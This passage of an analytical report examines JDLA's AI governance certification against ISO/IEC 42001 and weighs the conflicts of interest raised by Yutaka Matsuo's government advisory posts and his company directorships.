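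Matsuo mentions no fee, no period of validity and no certified company. The consultant's fee is in addition to whatever JDLA charges. The AI company Elith started offering support for JDLA's governance certification in April 2026, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *Elith Begins AI Governance Certification Support* (2026), an automated summary of a company announcement. This shows that a supplier expects demand, but it doesn't show that any customer has paid.

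### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, also requires a company to assess and treat its AI risks, but as part of a complete management system. Unlike the C certification, it requires internal audits, in which the company checks at planned intervals whether people follow its rules, and management reviews, in which top managers look at the results and decide what to change.

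| | C certification | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A whole legal entity | The activities the company puts in scope |
| Internal audit and management review | Not required | Required |
| Who reviews the company | JDLA | A certification body |
| Consultant | An approved JDLA member, before applying | Optional |

The C certification is smaller than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but can cover more of a company. *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* (伏田, 2026) describes the ISO certificate that the IT group NTT DATA obtained in November 2025, which covers the development and supply of one generative AI product, LITRON Generative Assistant. A customer who saw only the ISO logo might assume that it covered all of NTT DATA's AI work. The C certification avoids that misunderstanding because it covers the whole company, though it examines the company less deeply.

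ISO certification is likely to take longer and cost more than JDLA's. According to a June 2026 summary by AI News NQ Analysis, the consultancy VLC Security Consulting promises ISO certification in eight to nine months at the earliest. It hopes for 30 orders worth ¥60 million in total over three years, or about ¥2 million per customer for advice alone. That figure is based on one firm's sales target, and nobody can calculate the saving without JDLA's prices.

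The two schemes also differ in who oversees the certifier. ISMS-AC (2026), a Japanese body that accredits certifiers of management systems, distinguishes between a company's self-declaration, an audit by its customer and a review by an independent third party. JDLA is a third party in this sense. But an accreditor can also assess the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and since August 2026 Japan has had a national standard for such bodies, 日本規格協会's *JIS Q 42006* (2026). In the C certification, JDLA sets the criteria, approves the consultants and judges the result.

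The weakest point of the certification is its reliance on consultants who are also dues-paying JDLA members. JDLA approved these companies itself, and would embarrass them if it often rejected their clients. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars those bodies from marketing their certificates as linked to a consultancy. JDLA need not follow this rule because it is not issuing an ISO certificate, but it could ease the concern by publishing how many applicants fail.

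### Does a lighter certificate help small firms?

Matsuo says that large companies are ahead in AI governance and that he wants companies of every size to take part. The case for a lighter scheme is good, because a firm of thirty people may have nobody who could audit colleagues impartially, and its managers probably discuss AI every week but not in a formal management review. If ISO/IEC 42001 were the only option, many such firms would do nothing. Listing their AI tools and putting someone in charge would be a real improvement, and the list might reveal tools that nobody had approved.

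Matsuo also argues that certification helps after an accident, because the company can show customers that it knew what AI it was using and had a system for managing it. This has some value, but it helps the company explain the harm more than it helps customers avoid it. The certification also doesn't cover individual products. Since July 2026, a cloud industry association has assessed individual cloud services that use generative AI, under a scheme described in J-CAST ニュース's *ASPIC、生成AI利用クラウドサービスの安全性を認定する新制度を開始* (2026). A buyer would learn more about a particular service from that scheme.

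A certificate is more likely to give false assurance as it ages. AISI Japan (2025), the government's AI Safety Institute, considers one-off assessment a poor fit for AI services that keep changing. It lists accreditation and standards bodies, but not JDLA, as members of its working group on the problem. Suppose a firm earns the C certification in April with five AI tools listed. By October its staff may be using nine, including an agent with access to customer records. An internal audit is meant to catch such changes, and an ISO certifier would normally also return every year. JDLA left out the internal audit to keep the scheme light, so the certificate's reliability depends heavily on whether, and how often, companies must renew it. Until that is clear, a customer should ask a certified supplier for the date of its certificate and its current list of AI tools.

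## How does the association connect industry with Matsuo's government roles?

JDLA has made few known submissions to the government, and most are about narrow subjects. Its closer connection is through its directors. Matsuo chairs the panel that advises the government on its AI law and national AI plan, and two other JDLA directors sit on it. Matsuo is also an outside director of SoftBank Group and Panasonic Holdings.

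### Matsuo's public posts

Matsuo was already advising the government when JDLA was a few months old. In slides from late 2017, he listed advisory work for five ministries and agencies, on subjects from industrial policy to financial technology. He joined a council on competition in digital markets in 2019 and one on the government's "new capitalism" programme in 2021.

The main posts since then are below. Most come from his University of Tokyo profile, and the rest from records of meetings.

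| Body | Role | Since | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council (national) | Chair | May 2023 | Met in June 2025 |
| AI Institutional Study Group (national) | Chair | 2024 | Interim report in February 2025 |
| Tokyo AI Strategy Council (metropolitan government) | Chair | 2024 | On his current profile |
| AI Strategy Expert Panel (national) | Chair | September 2025 | Met in October 2026 |
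| Council for Japan's Growth Strategy | Expert member | 2025 | Met in October 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Member | February 2026 | Term runs to February 2029 |
| Cabinet Secretariat panel on national security | Member | 2026 | On his current profile |
| AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council (national) | Expert member | October 2026 | Met in October 2026 |

These bodies are all advisory and cannot pass laws, spend public money or give orders to companies. A chair has a little more influence than other members because he runs the discussion and summarizes it for ministers, but officials prepare the drafts. At the Expert Panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, the members elected Matsuo chair and commented on an outline of the national AI plan, which the minister in charge had already presented to the rest of the Cabinet a week earlier.

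The Expert Panel is now the most important of the national AI bodies he chairs. The Cabinet Office's minutes for April 2026 still list Matsuo as chair, and the panel held its seventh meeting that October. In practice it has replaced the AI Strategy Council, whose eight original members all sit on it. At the council's June 2025 meeting, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised a new expert body by the autumn and asked the members to keep helping there, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes (内閣府, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2025). It is unclear whether the government formally closed the council or the study group, and Matsuo's profile still lists both.

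Matsuo is only one of ten outside experts on the newest body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, and two ministers preside over it. Nine experts spoke at its thirty-minute first meeting, according to *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026), an article on the small news site 日本時事新聞 about the official minutes. Matsuo can't have had more than a few minutes to speak, though he also submitted a paper with eleven goals for 2030.

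The UN panel is meant to give governments a shared scientific account of AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Matsuo therefore does not represent the Japanese government on the panel. The members' term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

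### From a discussion paper to the AI law

The AI Strategy Council first met on 11 May 2023 and produced a discussion paper fifteen days later. The paper, which JDLA summarised in its July 2024 slides, compared generative AI with the internal combustion engine and argued that it suited Japan, partly because the workforce was shrinking and people liked robots. It named seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
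- more sophisticated crime
- false information that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- harm to education
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The council wanted AI developers, providers and users to assess their own risks first, with a framework that involved the government only where necessary. It thought the state's most important job in AI development was to supply computing power and data.

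A year later the council moved on to regulation. The agenda in 内閣府's *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024) lists a paper on the approach to AI rules and one by Matsuo on what generative AI could do for industry. The AI Institutional Study Group, a separate group of legal and regulatory experts, then worked out the details. Its joint interim report with the council in February 2025 proposed stronger central coordination, a national plan, guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's common principles for advanced AI), and state investigations followed by advice to businesses. The science minister was still presenting these proposals from Matsuo's group in July 2025.

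The Cabinet approved a bill on 28 February 2025, parliament passed it on 28 May, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law contains all the main proposals. It set up a headquarters of ministers for AI strategy and requires a basic plan and guidelines. The overlap is good evidence that the expert bodies and the government agreed, but not that the experts led. The Cabinet approved the bill in the same month as the report, so officials must have been drafting it while the experts were still deliberating.

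The law has no penalties. If an AI service lets users make convincing fake videos of real people, the government can investigate and then advise or guide the provider. It can't fine the provider for ignoring the advice, though other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply.

In June 2025, one council member defended this design by arguing that authorities with strong penalties often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, whereas officials and companies can raise problems early if nobody fears punishment. This is plausible for companies that want to stay on good terms with the government, but much less so for an anonymous service abroad. In April 2026, another expert, the law professor Naoto Ikegai, told the panel that the law relied on voluntary cooperation to collect information and that its guidance needed to be more effective.

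The government panel's working group on the legal system will now discuss amending the law, because misuse or unexpected behaviour of powerful AI could seriously endanger people's lives, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). The same article names Matsuo as a member of a different working group, which is choosing indicators for the AI plan.

The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, and the government reviews it at least once a year. A second version followed in July 2026, and officials expect a third around June 2027.

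### What passes between JDLA and the government

JDLA's clearest attempt to shape a policy document was its set of proposals for the economy ministry's guidelines on AI contracts. It is not known which proposals the ministry accepted. JDLA also supported a survey on the use of machine learning in industry and the safety of AI, run by NEDO, the state agency that funds industrial technology. It reported both activities to a minister on 19 December 2018. The meeting gave JDLA direct access to the minister, but most of the slides were about the exams and the people who took them.

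JDLA says it runs Di-Lite, which sets out the digital knowledge that everyone in business should have, jointly with the government. Di-Lite covers the syllabuses of JDLA's G exam, the state's IT Passport and a data science exam. This gives some official recognition to the G exam, which JDLA charges for but no one is required to take.

JDLA's public members are all local bodies, which have no say over national AI law. Membership may bring them advice and bring JDLA more exam candidates. JDLA also passes information from the government to industry. At a forum on digital skills in Ehime in July 2024, its executive director presented the AI Strategy Council's paper and an economy ministry official's slides to a local audience.

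Three of JDLA's fourteen board members sit on the sixteen-member Expert Panel: Matsuo, Arisa Ema and Yousuke Okada of ABEJA. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, one of JDLA's expert members, is also on the panel. Matsuo, Ema and Kitano had been on the AI Strategy Council since 2023. The official lists give their university or company posts and do not mention JDLA, so they attend as individuals rather than as its delegates.

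JDLA's directors also do not all argue for the same things. In September 2025 the minister wanted Japan to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Ema asked for the word "trustworthy" to be included in that slogan, for care to prevent biased systems from further harming people who are already disadvantaged, and for an open debate on military uses. Okada stressed that companies should build their own governance because laws and guidelines might come too late. Ema's requests are hard to reconcile with the idea that JDLA's directors simply argue for what industry wants.

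Some of the government's priorities resemble JDLA's. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's main themes were AI for particular industries and AI in robots and other machines, which fits Matsuo's long-standing interest in manufacturing. But focusing on these areas is an obvious strategy for Japan, and Kitano and others on the panel also favour it.

In April 2026 Matsuo told the panel that the government should organise its policy tools systematically, and listed laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies. JDLA sells two of these, qualifications and certification. Others also raised them. At the first meeting, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka had called for a discussion of third-party certification. Miho Naganuma of NEC wanted the state to set out a framework of qualifications. The minutes of these two meetings contain no endorsement of JDLA's certificates.

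### Company ties

Matsuo has been an outside director of SoftBank Group, the technology investor run by Masayoshi Son, since June 2019. According to SoftBank Group's *Biography* (2024), he also sits on the committee that handles nominations and pay. The board acknowledges that he has no management experience, but its stated reasons for wanting him as a director include his expertise in AI and his membership of "Government-led working groups".

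SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, and Matsuo has publicly defended that investment. In *Driving Toward ASI with a Bold Balance of Offense and Defense*, a message in SoftBank's annual report, Matsuo (2025) praises OpenAI's speed and argues that ChatGPT's brand will keep competitors out. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) The president of OpenAI Japan is a director of JDLA, so the association's chair and one of its directors both have duties to companies that gain if OpenAI does well.

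Matsuo joined the board of Panasonic Holdings in 2025. Panasonic had already supported an AI course taught by his laboratory in 2017, along with seven other companies, including Toyota and Mizuho. The laboratory had also done joint research with companies such as Toyota, Microsoft and Recruit. Since 2024, Matsuo has been a director of the AI Robot Association.

Matsuo has been a technical adviser to the Matsuo Institute, a company that supplies AI expertise to businesses, since 2020. On 17 November 2026 the Institute announced a partnership with the banking group MUFG and Third Intelligence, an AI developer that the Institute helped to found. As the trade magazine IT Leaders reported, each has a separate job:

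- MUFG supports the Institute and start-ups from Matsuo's laboratory, and puts Third Intelligence's AI to use.
- The Institute gives MUFG expertise and people.
- Third Intelligence develops the AI and products based on it.

JDLA is not a party to the agreement. The agreement is not exclusive, since MUFG already works with OpenAI, Google and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, whose co-founder Ren Ito is also on the Expert Panel. It is not known whether Matsuo has a financial interest in the Institute or Third Intelligence.

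### Matsuo on regulation and risk

Matsuo supports regulation that helps people adopt AI. In the SoftBank message, he calls the idea behind the 2025 law "fundamentally sound" and writes that innovation and risk management "are not trade-offs". He argues that clear rules on privacy, security, transparency and accountability give people the confidence to use AI, and that wider use leads to more innovation.

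This is often true. A hospital that doesn't know who is liable for a wrong diagnosis may avoid AI, so a clear rule would help. But the argument works best for risks that put customers off. Requiring months of testing before a powerful model is released would slow developers down even if customers were eager to use it, and someone would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the delay. The message mentions the spread of misinformation as a risk but doesn't discuss AI that escapes human control, although it is about a company trying to build superintelligence.

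Matsuo has spoken to the government mainly about the opportunities AI offers Japan. In June 2025 he told the prime minister that Japan had a lot of room to grow because it had been slow to digitise, and that he hoped AI would improve medical care, speed up administration and make robots more capable. He also wanted more start-ups and trained people, so that Japan would spend less on foreign digital services. In September he said it was time for a counterattack, repeating a phrase the minister had just used.

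In a slide from his March 2025 talk, Matsuo described the AI bill as an attempt to build a system that could be a model for the world, with both development and safety. In an earlier slide, which JDLA used in its July 2024 talk, his laboratory wrote that Japan had started from a difficult position but had "kept playing the best moves" in policy for a year. The laboratory listed more computing power, the AI Safety Institute and the guidelines for business among these moves, and noted that the AI Strategy Council had discussed them all. This assessment may be right, but Matsuo chairs that council, so he is not the best person to judge these policies.

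### Is there a conflict of interest?

Governments have good reason to want advisers like Matsuo. At the June 2025 meeting, one council member said technical problems that looked impossible when the council began two years earlier were now almost solved. Officials who change posts every few years can't easily keep up with such rapid progress, and people who build or buy AI can tell them which rules would work. Seven of the sixteen members of Matsuo's panel work for companies, which are named in the member list.

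The worry is that the same people gain or lose from what they recommend. In October 2026, for example, Okada gave the panel a paper on using AI safely. He warned that combining outside services complicates data flows and leaves companies unable to check what happens inside each service, and he recommended managing everything on a single platform. ABEJA sells such a platform. The advice may be sound, but if the panel heard it only from a seller, it should also consult someone who doesn't sell these platforms.

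Matsuo's position raises a similar question. His working group is considering whether to make the amount of public and private investment an official measure of the AI plan's success. Such a measure would encourage spending on AI, which SoftBank would probably welcome. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense that a second duty could affect his judgement. It is not evidence that his judgement was affected, and the published minutes do not show him asking for anything on behalf of SoftBank, Panasonic or JDLA.

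SoftBank classifies Matsuo as an "independent officer", which under Tokyo Stock Exchange rules means an outside director or auditor who is unlikely to have a conflict of interest with ordinary shareholders. The classification concerns whether he can oppose Son on their behalf, and the company says he has spoken up for minority shareholders. It does not cover whether he is independent of SoftBank when he advises the government. If anything, a director who takes shareholders' interests seriously has more reason to care how policy affects the company.

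Disclosure of Matsuo's company posts is patchy. The national panel's member list and minutes describe him only as a University of Tokyo professor. The United Nations' *Panel Members* adds that he chairs the Japanese panel but leaves out these posts. His university profile lists them, but a reader of the minutes would have to know to look there. The Expert Panel adopted operating rules at its first meeting, but it is unclear whether they require members to declare outside interests or to leave the room when an item affects them.

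It is also unclear whether anyone has publicly criticised the overlap. The government and company pages about his posts contain no objections, but objections would not normally appear there. The Cabinet Office could address much of the problem with little effort by listing every member's company and association posts beside their name and recording in the minutes when a member sits out a discussion.
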